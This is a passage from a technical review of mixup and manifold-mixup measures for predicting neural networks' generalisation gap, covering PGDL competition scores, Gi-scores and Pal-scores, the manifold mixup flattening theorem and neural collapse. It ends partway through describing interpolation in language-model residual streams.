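|---|---|---|---|
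| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2: SVHN | 22.75 | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4: CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 30.30 | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| 5: CINIC-10 | 19.51 | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| 6: Oxford Flowers (hidden) | 35.30 | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| 7: Oxford Pets (hidden) | 9.99 | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST (hidden) | 7.75 | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, flips and crops (hidden) | 14.18 | 25.86 | 20.78 |
| Average of Tasks 1–5 | 18.14 | 19.94 | 31.56 |
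| Average of hidden tasks | 16.81 | 22.92 | 13.93 |

The combined entry won with a score of 22.92. By the earlier rough conversion, it ranked about 87% of pairs correctly on Oxford Flowers and about 68% on Fashion-MNIST.

Most of the winning score came from the mixing. Mixing alone would have averaged 16.81 on the hidden tasks, and the second-highest score in the final phase was 13.93, also from Natekar and Sharma. Averaging pairs of training images and counting mistakes would therefore have won the competition without the clustering index. The index raised the score on all four hidden tasks, by 1.5 to 11.7 points, but lowered it by 3.6 on Task 5, which was not one of the hidden tasks.

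Mixing did worst on the two tasks with VGG-like networks, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The type of network seems to matter, because mixing scored 14.18 on Task 9, which also uses CIFAR-10 but with Network in Network models. This isn't a clean comparison, though, because the two CIFAR-10 tasks also differ in whether the networks trained on flipped and cropped images. On Fashion-MNIST, the best and worst networks are also only 3.2 points apart in test accuracy, so many pairs differ by less than a point, and a test on a few thousand blends can easily get such pairs wrong.

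The 0.00 on the first task is surprising, since the test accuracies there range from 67% to 86%. The CMI score keeps the lowest result over all choices of two settings, so for at least one choice, such as the number of convolutional blocks and the batch size, accuracy on blends gave practically no information beyond the settings themselves. It may still have been related to test accuracy across the 96 networks. The VGG-like networks had either one block or three, and a difference that large could account for much of the spread in accuracy. But another measure did give information beyond the settings, because the clustering index on a late layer scored 25.22.

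### Margins on mixed samples

Two networks that classify every mixed sample correctly get the same accuracy score, even if one of them came very close to a mistake each time. As an alternative, Natekar and Sharma measured the margin, the distance from a sample to the nearest point where the predicted class changes.

Finding the exact distance is impractical in a deep network, so they used an approximation that treats the network as linear near the sample. If z_a and z_b are the logits of the two highest classes and h is the hidden representation of the blend, the distance is about

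$$d = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\lVert \nabla_h z_a - \nabla_h z_b \rVert}$$

The margin is the lead of the top class divided by the steepest rate at which that lead can change as h moves. A lead of 6 that can change by 2 per unit of distance gives a margin of 3. If it can change by 12 per unit, the margin is 0.5, although the prediction is the same. The published code gives misclassified blends a negative margin. It averages the margins over the blends, divides by a measure of how much the representations vary, and reverses the sign, so that small margins predict a large gap.

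Natekar and Sharma tested how well margins predict generalisation when measured on ordinary training images, altered images and same-class blends. On SVHN the scores were 39.95, 44.60 and 47.33. Blends scored highest of the standard versions, but only about seven points above ordinary images, and a version with alterations tuned to the data reached 48.34. On CIFAR-10 the three scores were 1.87, 5.73 and 1.11, so blending didn't help there.

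The average score for margins on mixed samples fell from 31.56 on the tasks that entrants could see to 13.93 on the hidden tasks in the final phase. The margins scored higher than the combined entry on Oxford Pets, 21.98 to 12.59, but lower on the other three hidden tasks. The type of network can't be the whole explanation for the fall, because the networks for SVHN and Oxford Flowers follow the same design, yet the score was 47.33 on SVHN and 11.46 on Oxford Flowers. Altered training images can't be the whole explanation either, because the lowest hidden score came from Fashion-MNIST, where the organisers used none.

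The gap between the two entries also depends heavily on Oxford Flowers, where the combined entry was ahead by more than 32 points. Without that dataset, the averages on the hidden tasks would have been 15.9 for the combined entry and 14.7 for the margins. A different choice of hidden tasks could easily have put the margins first.

An entrant who had only one submission and judged by the first four tasks would have chosen the margins over the winning measure. The organisers allowed three submissions in the final phase, and Natekar and Sharma used one each for the combined entry, margins on blends and margins on altered images. Mouton regards these as the only truly reliable scores on the hidden tasks. The runners-up used their three submissions on different settings of one method, and later researchers had access to all the networks while developing their measures.

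## What is gained by varying the mixing proportion?

The winning entry of the PGDL competition tested every network at one mixing proportion, an even blend. Two networks can be equally accurate at that proportion even though one classifies its training images correctly until they are almost half mixed and the other starts making mistakes as soon as a little of a second image is mixed in. Schiff and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at a series of proportions.

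### Building the curve

The tester blends pairs of training samples into (1−s)x₁ + s·x₂, where s is the share of the second sample, and checks whether the network predicts the label of x₁. A(s) is the fraction of blends for which it does. Measuring A(s) at evenly spaced values of s gives the perturbation-response curve. At s = 0 the blends are ordinary training images, so the curve starts at the training accuracy, which is 99% or higher on the PGDL benchmark.

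The curve can stop at a mixing proportion of one half for same-class pairs, because a proportion of 0.6 gives the same blend as 0.4 with the two images swapped. For different-class pairs, it stops just below one half because an even blend has no single correct label.

Finding pairs takes little work. For same-class mixing, the program sorts a batch by label and pairs neighbouring images. For different-class mixing, it pairs images at random, since most random pairs have different labels. In both cases it discards pairs of the wrong kind. Schiff and colleagues used 180 batches at each value of s, and the scores were stable when they repeated the measurement 20 times with different random batches. The computation stayed well within the competition's time limit on all eight tasks.

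*Gi and Pal Scores* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the work, gives a reason for using each kind of pair. A network that answers "cat" for every blend of two cat images probably has similar representations for all cats. If a dog image is mixed into a cat image and the network keeps answering "cat" until the blend is nearly half dog, it probably has well-separated clusters for the two classes. Mixing in a second image predicted the generalisation gap better than adding random noise.

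A curve over mixing proportions can also reveal mistakes that a midpoint test misses. *Neural Expansion* (2026) tracks the predicted class of a small fully connected network along straight lines from MNIST training images to test images of the same class. On some lines the class never changes, but when it does change before the test image, it often changes several times. A network can therefore be wrong at a mixing proportion of 0.3 and right again at 0.5, and a midpoint test would miss the error. These examples come from one small network, so they don't show how common the pattern is in larger ones.

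### The Gi-score and the Pal-score

To compare networks, the tester has to reduce each curve to a single number. Schiff and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the study of income inequality. The Gini coefficient compares the cumulative income of a population with the straight line it would follow if everyone earned the same. The Gi-score compares the cumulative accuracy of a network with that of an ideal network, which is always right. Write C(s) for the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to s, and m for the largest share, one half. For the ideal network C(s) = s, so

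$$\text{Gi} = \frac{\int_0^m \big(s - C(s)\big)\,ds}{m^2/2}$$

The Gi-score is the area between the two cumulative curves divided by the area under the ideal one. A score of 0 means that mixing never causes a mistake, and a higher score predicts a larger generalisation gap. Unlike the Gini coefficient, which is 0 whenever incomes are equal, however low, the Gi-score also penalises accuracy that is evenly low. A network with 60% accuracy at every mixing proportion would have a Gi-score of 0.4.

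The Pal-score is named after the Palma ratio, which divides the income of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. The Pal-score divides the area under a network's accuracy curve over the top 60% of mixing strengths (shares from 0.2 to 0.5) by the area over the bottom 10% (0 to 0.05). The ideal network scores 0.3/0.05 = 6, and a lower score predicts a larger generalization gap. Schiff and colleagues left out the range between them because they expected networks to differ less there.

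Three networks could all have 60% accuracy at an even blend but differ at other proportions. One network's accuracy might fall steadily, another's might drop to 60% by a share of 0.25 and stay there, and the third might make no mistakes until 0.25 and then become less accurate.

| Network | s = 0 | s = 0.125 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.375 | s = 0.5 | Gi-score | Pal-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
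| Steady | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0.133 | 4.41 |
| Early | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.233 | 3.79 |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 0.033 | 5.00 |

For the steady network, A(s) = 1 − 0.8s, so C(s) = s − 0.4s² and the gap to the ideal is 0.4s². The area of that gap from 0 to 0.5 is 0.0167, and dividing by the ideal area of 0.125 gives 0.133.

For the early network, the gap is 0.8s² up to a share of s = 0.25, where it reaches 0.05, and then grows linearly with slope 0.4. The areas under the two parts are 0.0042 and 0.0250. Dividing their sum, 0.0292, by 0.125 gives 0.233.

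The three networks would look equally good if judged by accuracy at equal mixing, but the late network is best and the early one worst on both of the other scores.

### The weight on each part of the curve

Swapping the order of integration turns the Gi-score into a weighted average of the accuracy lost at each share:

$$\text{Gi} = \int_0^m \frac{2(m-s)}{m^2}\,\big(1 - A(s)\big)\,ds$$

The weight is highest at s = 0 and falls linearly to zero at s = m. Three quarters of the weight lies on shares below 0.25. The even blend, the only point Natekar and Sharma measured, has no weight.

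The same formula shows that the Gi-score mostly measures early failures. If the network's answer for a pair of images changes once, at share s, and doesn't change back, the pair adds (1 − s/m)² to the average. A pair that fails at a share of 0.1 adds 0.64, one that fails at 0.25 adds 0.25, and one that fails at 0.4 adds 0.04.

### Results on the benchmark

Schiff and colleagues computed their scores for all 550 networks in the benchmark. With mixing at the input, the CMI scores, averaged over the eight tasks, were as follows:

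| Measure | Average CMI score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at equal mixing, same class | 17.48 |
| Gi-score, different classes | 18.49 |
| Gi-score, same class | 21.41 |
| Winning PGDL entry (equal mixing × clustering index) | 21.43 |
| Gi-score, same class, combined with accuracy at equal mixing | 23.62 |

Using the whole curve raised the same-class score by about four points and brought it level with the winning entry, without any clustering index. By the rough conversion from the previous section, a score of 17.48 corresponds to ranking about 74% of pairs of networks correctly, 21.41 to about 77%, and 23.62 to about 78%. The gain matters on a leaderboard, but it amounts to only a few more correct rankings per hundred pairs.

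The Pal-score was usually a little worse than the Gi-score. In the early version of the paper, it averaged 18.6 for same-class pairs, compared with 21.3 for the Gi-score, and it was worse on seven of the eight tasks.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The Gi-scores in the next table come from the early version, whose averages differ from the later ones by about 0.1 or less.

| Task | Equal mixing | Gi, same class | Gi, different classes | Gi (same class) with equal mixing |
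|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.03 | 0.82 | 3.12 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, flips and crops | 14.18 | 31.73 | 34.78 | 33.16 |
| SVHN | 22.75 | 40.99 | 26.86 | 38.08 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 30.30 | 22.80 | 20.92 | 33.76 |
| CINIC-10 | 19.51 | 11.49 | 6.68 | 20.33 |
| Oxford Flowers | 35.30 | 40.56 | 33.35 | 40.06 |
| Oxford Pets | 9.99 | 16.80 | 17.80 | 13.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.75 | 5.22 | 4.49 | 10.30 |

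Accuracy at equal mixing beat both Gi-scores by seven points or more on the two CINIC-10 tasks, and by less on Fashion-MNIST. Perhaps the CINIC-10 networks differ mainly in how they handle heavily mixed images, which the Gi-score almost ignores. But the CINIC-10 tasks are also the only ones that use fully convolutional networks, so the cause could equally be the networks' design.

The same-class Gi-score's overall advantage over equal mixing comes from two tasks, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with flips and crops, where it was ahead by about 18 points each. On the other six tasks, equal mixing was ahead by an average of 0.9 points. The benchmark therefore gives only weak support for replacing the single mixing proportion with the Gi-score.

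### Combining the curve with its endpoint

The evidence for using both is stronger. The combined measure scored higher than equal mixing alone on seven of the eight tasks, and on the remaining one, CIFAR-10 with VGG-like networks, both scores were close to zero. It also scored higher than either of its components on both CINIC-10 tasks, on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with flips and crops.

Schiff and colleagues used principal component analysis to combine the Gi-score with accuracy at equal mixing. For each task, they plotted every network as a point with these two numbers as coordinates, found the line along which the points spread out most, and used each network's position on that line as its score. This doesn't require test accuracies, but it needs a group of networks, so it can't score a network on its own.

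They suggest that the curve is informative both in how quickly accuracy falls and in how far it has fallen near a mixing proportion of one half, where the blend is farthest from any training image. The weights in the Gi-score are consistent with this, because the combination adds the point that the Gi-score leaves out. The CINIC-10 results are also consistent with it.

Combining the Gi-score with the Pal-score, both from same-class pairs, makes the role of the even blend less clear. This combination averaged 23.54 without a separate measurement at one half, almost the same as the 23.62 for the combination with accuracy at equal mixing. The Pal-score covers the upper part of the curve, so the result still suggests that heavily mixed images add information. On CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, however, the combination with the Pal-score scored only 12.89, against 20.33 with accuracy at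 equal mixing. On Oxford Pets it scored higher, with 18.00 against 13.19.

How the scores are combined also matters. A plain average of the Gi-score and the equal-mixing result scored 17.03, worse than the Gi-score alone. One probable reason is that a high Gi-score is bad and a high accuracy is good, so adding them cancels part of the signal, whereas principal component analysis picks up the opposite signs from the data. But using principal component analysis to combine all the Gi-scores and Pal-scores gave an average of only 14.32. Schiff and colleagues point out that it always follows the largest differences between networks, which need not have anything to do with generalisation.

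### The risk of choosing among many variants

The 23.62 result is the best known of many. In an appendix, Schiff and colleagues report 87 combinations of their scores, some of which mix at the first hidden layer. Fifteen of the 87 beat the winning entry's 21.43. The highest average, 23.83, came from the same two scores that produced 23.62, after rescaling each to the same spread.

When someone tries this many variants on the same eight tasks, some will do well by luck. For the VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, for example, nearly every measure scored below 10, but averaging two Pal-scores gave 24.84. That average scored 11.94 on the eight tasks overall, so it would have been a poor choice.

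Luck could also explain part of the combined measure's lead over the winning entry. The lead averages 2.2 points but ranges from −3.9 on Oxford Flowers to +7.3 on CIFAR-10 with flips and crops. With only eight tasks, the standard error of the average is about 1.3 points, and that doesn't account for having picked a good variant.

Mouton and colleagues make a related criticism and argue that researchers should evaluate the hidden tasks only once. Later papers, including this one, don't appear to have kept the hidden tasks apart from the others. They don't report separate averages or mention setting either group aside.

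The published scores allow a partial check. These are the averages for the two groups:

| Measure | Tasks 1–5 | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| Gi-score, same class | 19.0 | 23.6 |
| Winning entry | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Gi-score with equal mixing | 23.1 | 24.2 |

Among the 31 combinations that use principal component analysis, the one that Schiff and colleagues proposed has the highest average on Tasks 1–5. The different-class Gi-score with equal mixing is second, 0.1 points behind. On the hidden tasks, these two score 24.2 and 23.4, and both beat the winning entry. A researcher who had seen only Tasks 1–5 would therefore have chosen the same combination, although the lead over the winning entry shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.3.

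This check can't cover decisions made before the list existed, such as the 60% and 10% in the Pal-score or the preference for mixing over noise. Schiff and colleagues had all eight tasks available when they made those decisions, so a clean test needs other networks. One possible source is DEMOGEN, an older collection of 756 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It includes ResNets, which the PGDL benchmark lacks.

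## What changes when the mixing is done inside the network?

Manifold mixup averages the hidden representations of two photographs instead of their pixels. Unlike the pixels, these representations change during training, so the lower layers can learn to arrange the samples in ways that make the blends easier to classify. This gives manifold mixup an advantage as a training method. As a test of trained networks, hidden-layer mixing has done much worse than input mixing, though researchers have compared the two only at the first layer.

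### One training step

A training step of manifold mixup, as Verma and colleagues define it, has five parts:

1. Pick a layer k at random from a list of eligible layers, which may include the input.
2. Run two batches of examples through the network up to layer k.
3. Average the two sets of representations with weights λ and 1−λ, and average the labels with the same weights.
4. Run the averages through the remaining layers.
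5. Compute the loss against the averaged labels and update all the weights, including those below layer k.

If g_k is the part of the network up to layer k and f_k is the rest, training minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(f_k(\lambda\, g_k(x_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g_k(x_2)),\; \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2\big)$$

over pairs of examples, values of λ and eligible layers. As in ordinary mixup, the second batch is a shuffled copy of the first. One draw of k and λ serves the whole batch, because separate draws for each example gave the same performance. For most of their residual networks, Verma and colleagues made three layers eligible: the input and the outputs of the first two blocks, where a block is a group of several layers.

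The test errors for PreActResNet-18, each with its best α, were as follows:

| Data | Standard training | Mixup | Manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.0% | 22.1% | 20.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 44.5% | 43.5% | 41.3% |

On SVHN, ordinary mixup had made the predicted probabilities worse, but manifold mixup improved them, reaching a test loss of 0.122, lower than with either standard training or mixup. Stronger mixing helped manifold mixup on CIFAR-10, where raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased its accuracy from 96.8% to 97.2%, while the accuracy of ordinary mixup stayed between 96.7% and 96.8%. On TinyImageNet, however, α = 2 cut the accuracy of manifold mixup to 48.1%, well below that of standard training.

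Manifold mixup's gains on distorted CIFAR-100 images were uneven. On images randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees, accuracy was 60.1% with manifold mixup and at most 56.5% with ordinary mixup. On strongly enlarged images, manifold mixup did slightly worse than standard training (11.5% against 12.7%).

### Averaging pixels or averaging angles

Verma and colleagues used an artificial task to show how much the choice of space can matter. They rendered images of digits from known factors, such as rotation angle. In one version, the training digits were rotated by −70 to −50 degrees in class 0 and by 50 to 80 degrees in class 1. The test images came from the gap between these ranges, with class 0 at −30 to −10 degrees and class 1 at 10 to 30 degrees.

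Suppose a training digit from class 0 is at −60 degrees, a digit from another class is at 70 degrees, and λ = 0.7. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits, which look like nothing in the test set. Averaging the angles gives a single digit at −21 degrees with the label "70% class 0", and a digit at −21 degrees belongs to class 0 in the test set.

| Task | Standard training | Pixels averaged | True factors averaged |
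|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, as above | 1.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Tell a 1 from a 7 at unfamiliar angles | 63.1% | 66.1% | 99.1% |

On the first task, both standard training and mixup were almost always wrong, whereas guessing would be right about 50% of the time on either task. Averaging the true factors worked because it produced realistic images from the missing range. Verma and colleagues call this an idealised version of their method, since it requires knowing the factors in advance. A real network has to learn its representations, and it may not learn one in which the average of two rotated digits is a digit at the angle in between.

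### Why the representations flatten

Where two segments between samples cross and their mixed labels disagree, a network trained with ordinary mixup can only predict a compromise, because the samples are fixed. In manifold mixup, the layers below the mixing point can move the samples apart. Verma and colleagues illustrate the conflict with red and blue points in a plane, where one pair of samples gives a location the label "50% blue" and another pair gives it the label "95% blue". The conflict disappears if the representations of each class stop varying in the directions that point towards the other class, because all segments through a given location then give it the same label.

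The manifold mixup theorem describes an ideal case with d classes and a hidden layer of at least d−1 units. It assumes that the lower layers can place each training example anywhere in the hidden space and that the upper layers can compute any function. Under these conditions, training can reach the lowest possible loss, and a linear function from the hidden space to the labels is enough to achieve that loss.

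With three classes, the proof comes down to a triangle. The hidden layer needs two units, so one can draw the hidden space as a plane. Put every cat at one corner of a triangle, every chicken at another and every dog at the last. A blend of a cat and a dog then lies on the edge between their corners, at the position given by λ. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, and those weights are the mixed label. Reading them off takes only a linear function and a constant. In general, the proof needs matrices A and H and a vector b such that

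$$A^{\top} H + b\,\mathbf{1}^{\top} = I$$

The columns of H are the corners, A and b define the linear function, and the identity matrix I contains the one-hot labels. I has rank d, and the term with b can supply one of those d dimensions, so AᵀH needs only rank d−1. That is why d−1 units are enough. (The proof takes the lowest loss to be zero. Cross-entropy on mixed labels has a higher minimum, but it reaches it at the same predictions.)

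If the layer has more units than the theorem requires, the samples of a class can spread out in any direction that the linear function ignores. The representations of each class then lie in a subspace with dim(H) − d + 1 dimensions, where dim(H) is the number of hidden units. This is the flattening result. Verma and colleagues add that in large hidden layers, the majority of directions will be empty within each class, but their own formula contradicts this:

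| Hidden units (ten classes) | Directions in which a class may vary | Directions in which it may not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 512 | 503 | 9 |

With ten classes, the theorem rules out variation within a class in nine directions, whatever the size of the layer. That is most of the directions only if the layer has fewer than 18 units. In a layer of 512 units, each class can still vary in 503 directions.

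The theorem shows that a flat arrangement reaches the minimum, but other arrangements can reach it too, so training need not produce a flat one. In a space of three or more dimensions, segments between scattered points almost never cross, so sufficiently flexible upper layers could fit all the mixed labels without any flattening. It is plausible that real networks would still drift towards flat representations, because these let the upper layers compute something much simpler, but whether they do has to be measured.

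### How much flattening there is

Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with several methods, then computed the singular values of each class's representations at the first hidden layer. Singular values measure how far a cloud of points extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions, so a flat cloud has a few large ones and many small ones. The last column below is the sum of all the singular values except the largest, divided by the largest.

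| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

They conclude that only manifold mixup reduces the sum of the smaller singular values. That is a little too strong, since ordinary mixup reduced it by 15%, though manifold mixup reduced it by 48%. Part of manifold mixup's reduction is overall shrinkage, because the largest singular value also fell, by 39%. Dividing the sum by the largest value corrects for this, and that ratio fell more modestly, from 1.52 to 1.29. Still, only manifold mixup had a lower ratio than standard training.

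Verma and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer of 12 or 30 units and mixed only there. Within each class, the smaller singular values again dropped sharply with manifold mixup, while ordinary mixup had no consistent effect. The flattening was weaker when the narrow layer came after one hidden layer instead of three, as one would expect if the lower layers do the rearranging. When all the classes were pooled, the singular values hardly differed between methods, so the variation was lost within classes and not across the hidden space as a whole. This fits the theorem, in which a class cannot vary in the directions that separate it from the others. These measurements come from fully connected networks on an easy dataset, so the amount of flattening in a large image classifier could be quite different.

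### Which layers have to learn, and where to mix

If manifold mixup helps by changing how the lower layers arrange the samples, it should help less when those layers can't respond to the mixing. Verma and colleagues tested this by blocking the gradient at the mixing layer, so that each batch updated only the layers above it. PreActResNet-18 then had a CIFAR-10 error of 4.33%, compared with 2.95% for full manifold mixup, 3.82% for ordinary mixup and 4.83% for standard training.

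They take this as evidence that manifold mixup works by changing the layers on both sides of the mixing point. But blocking the gradient also reduces how much the lower layers are trained. With the input and two blocks as eligible layers, the first block learns only when mixing happens at the input, in about one batch in three. This may explain some of the lost accuracy.

They also varied the list of eligible layers. These accuracies come from a longer training run, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones:

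| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 95.3% | 76.4% |
| input only (ordinary mixup) | 96.7% | 78.2% |
| block 1 only | 96.1% | 78.7% |
| block 2 only | 95.2% | 76.5% |
| blocks 1 and 2 | 96.4% | 78.7% |
| input and block 1 | 96.9% | 78.9% |
| input, blocks 1 and 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| input, blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 96.9% | 80.2% |

Mixing only after the second block was no better than standard training. On CIFAR-10, every set of eligible layers that included the input beat every set that didn't. Much of the gain there therefore seems to come from ordinary mixup, with mixing in the hidden layers adding to it. On CIFAR-100, mixing only after the first block was slightly better than mixing only the input.

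The training loss fell fastest when the mixing was deepest. Verma and colleagues consider this an advantage, because ordinary mixup can make a network underfit. But deep mixing alone did not improve test accuracy, so a low training loss on blends may also be a bad sign. With many layers before the mixing point, a network may be able to arrange its samples so that the blends are easy to fit without treating actual images any differently.

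### The last layer under ordinary mixup

Ordinary mixup also changes the hidden representations, even though it mixes only the inputs. Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, examined the last hidden layer, just before the classifier. Under standard training, the representations in this layer tend towards a regular arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse. The representations of each class gather around a single point. These points are equally far from their common centre and as far apart as possible, and the classifier's weight vector for each class points towards that class's point. With three classes, the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two of them, measured from the centre, is about 96 degrees.

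Fisher and colleagues trained a wide residual network and a vision transformer with mixup on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They picked three classes at random, ran blends of training images through the network and projected the last-layer representations onto the plane of the triangle formed by those classes. Same-class blends gathered at the corners, whatever λ was. Different-class blends formed channels along the decision boundaries rather than lying along the triangle's edges, with the most points near λ = 0.5. In networks trained without mixup, blends of both kinds lay loosely around the corners, and nearly even blends were scattered over the space in between.

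The softmax explains why the blends leave the edges. The logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so if the blends lay on an edge, their logits would change linearly with λ. But the best log-odds under mixup follow a curve that is steep near λ = 0 and λ = 1. With α = 1, half of all blends have λ between 0.25 and 0.75, where the best log-odds lie between −1.1 and 1.1. If the corners correspond to log-odds of 6 and −6, half of the blends fall in the middle 18% of the range.

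The classes not being mixed matter too. Suppose there are ten classes, and at each class's corner its logit is 6 higher than the other nine logits. Halfway along the edge between cat and dog, the logits for those two would be only 3 higher than the rest, and the other eight classes would together get about 17% of the probability. The mixed label gives those eight none, so the loss pushes nearly even blends outwards, beyond the edge.

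When Fisher and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, which compares the outputs with the labels directly, blends of samples from different classes became simple averages of the corners. These averages form the triangle in the manifold mixup proof, and the softmax appears to explain why ordinary classifiers produce a different arrangement.

They also calculated the best last-layer representations, treating each one as a free variable, penalising large values and assuming that the classifier's weights had the regular arrangement. The best position for a same-class blend doesn't depend on λ, while the best position for a different-class blend is a combination of the two classes' weight vectors that changes with λ. The predicted channels form a hexagon. In some of the trained networks, the nearly even blends lay further out than this. Moving the predicted points outwards in the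 same way raised the loss only slightly, so training only weakly favours one shape over the other. When the researchers fixed the classifier in the regular arrangement from the start, the network's channels looked more like the hexagon. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.35%, against 97.30% for the ordinary mixup network.

The channels could also explain why mixup improves calibration. A nearly even blend lies close to a decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low and a small disturbance can change the predicted class, so confidence and accuracy fall together. This explanation is reasonable for blends of training images, but for test photographs it depends on uncertain images landing in the same channels, which Fisher and colleagues expect but did not measure.

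They also looked at earlier layers by following blends of two pairs of CIFAR-10 images through the vision transformer. When a blend of images from different classes contained only a little of one image, its representation first moved towards the other image's class and changed direction only in the deeper layers. They suggest that ordinary mixup produces something like manifold mixup in the earlier layers, but two pairs of images are weak evidence for that. They also cite a 2022 finding by Chaudhry and colleagues that networks trained with mixup are more linear near the input and the output than in the middle.

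### Hidden-layer mixing as a test

Natekar and Sharma also defined a hidden-layer version of their test, which averages the representations of two same-class images at a chosen layer instead of the images themselves. The rest of the test stays the same. On the two public tasks of the PGDL benchmark, mixing at the first convolutional layer did slightly better than mixing at the input for CIFAR-10 and much worse for SVHN.

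Schiff and colleagues ran both kinds of mixing on all eight tasks. They also computed the Gi-score, which summarises accuracy over many mixing proportions, for both. The input scores below come from the final version of their paper and differ slightly from those in the early version.

| Task | Even blend, input | Even blend, first layer | Gi, different classes, input | Gi, different classes, first layer |
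|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.03 | 2.24 | 3.03 | 7.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-like | 7.75 | 0.19 | 4.48 | 16.16 |
| CIFAR-10, flips and crops | 14.18 | 2.88 | 34.34 | 22.59 |
| SVHN | 22.75 | 12.11 | 26.58 | 12.17 |
| Oxford Flowers | 35.30 | 0.03 | 33.05 | 7.52 |
| Oxford Pets | 9.99 | 0.13 | 18.46 | 4.68 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 30.30 | 4.23 | 21.01 | 12.58 |
| CINIC-10 | 19.51 | 4.84 | 6.96 | 8.39 |
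| Average | 17.48 | 3.33 | 18.49 | 11.49 |

An average of 3.33 corresponds to ranking roughly 61% of pairs of networks correctly, against 74% for input mixing. The same-class Gi-score also fell, from 21.41 at the input to 8.29 at the first layer. The clear exceptions are the two tasks with VGG-like networks, where different-class mixing did better at the first layer than at the input. On Fashion-MNIST, its first-layer score of 16.16 was far above the winning entry's 9.24. The Pal-score shows the same pattern on both tasks, so the result probably isn't an artifact of one formula. Schiff and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

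The size of the drop is surprising because the two kinds of mixing are so similar. A convolution only multiplies and adds, so averaging its outputs for two images gives exactly its output for the averaged image. The difference must come from what follows the convolution within the layer, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Suppose that before ReLU, a unit has the value −2 for one cat image and 4 for another. Averaging the pixels gives the unit a value of 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Averaging after ReLU gives the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. Mixing after ReLU keeps more of what each image activates, because a negative value from one image can no longer cancel a positive value from the other.

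Blends of hidden representations may be easier to classify than blends of inputs. If most networks get nearly all of them right, the test will do little to rank the networks. Mouton and colleagues found something similar with fragmentation, the number of separate class regions on a plane through three samples. They drew planes through the hidden representations of three same-class images at each convolutional layer, and fragmentation fell steadily with depth.

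They then used Kendall's rank correlation to check how well fragmentation predicted the generalisation gap at different depths. This correlation is 1 if a measure ranks all networks correctly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse.

| Where the planes lie | Average, Tasks 1–5 | Average, hidden tasks | Task 1 (CIFAR-10, VGG-like) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.45 | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| First hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.31 |
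| Last hidden layer | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.54 means the measure ranks 77% of pairs correctly, and 0.16 means 58%. A related measure, the share of the plane that the network assigns to a wrong class, behaved similarly. Mouton and colleagues think fragmentation becomes so rare in the deeper layers that it can no longer separate good networks from bad ones.

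Task 1 is an exception. Fragmentation ranked those networks worse than chance at the input, but ranked 84% of pairs correctly at the last hidden layer. Natekar and Sharma's clustering index had also worked far better on this task near the end of the network than at the first layer. For these networks, the useful information seems to be in the late layers, where nobody has tried mixing. This doesn't hold for all VGG-like networks, since on Fashion-MNIST fragmentation was more informative at the input (0.53) than at the last hidden layer (0.33).

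The published scores are therefore weak evidence about hidden-layer mixing in general. Neither Natekar and Sharma nor Schiff and colleagues studied any layer beyond the first, though the latter's results suggest that even mixing there adds something to mixing at the input. Multiplying the same-class Pal-scores from the input and the first layer raised the average from 18.65 for the input alone to 22.08, and results improved on seven of the eight tasks. The last hidden layer would be an obvious one to test next, since networks of any depth have one.

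### Between two prompts

Researchers have done most of their interpolation in language models inside the network, because there is no natural way to average two words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. Each layer adds to that vector, and interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token.

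Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one prompt's vector to another's in small steps:

1. Run prompts A and B and record the vector at the last token after the first layer, a for one and b for the other.
2. Run prompt A again, but replace a with (1−s)a + sb, where s is the share of prompt B.
3. Measure the distance between the resulting last-layer vector and its normal value for prompt A.
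4. Repeat for 50 values of s from 0 to 1, and divide every distance by the one at s = 1.

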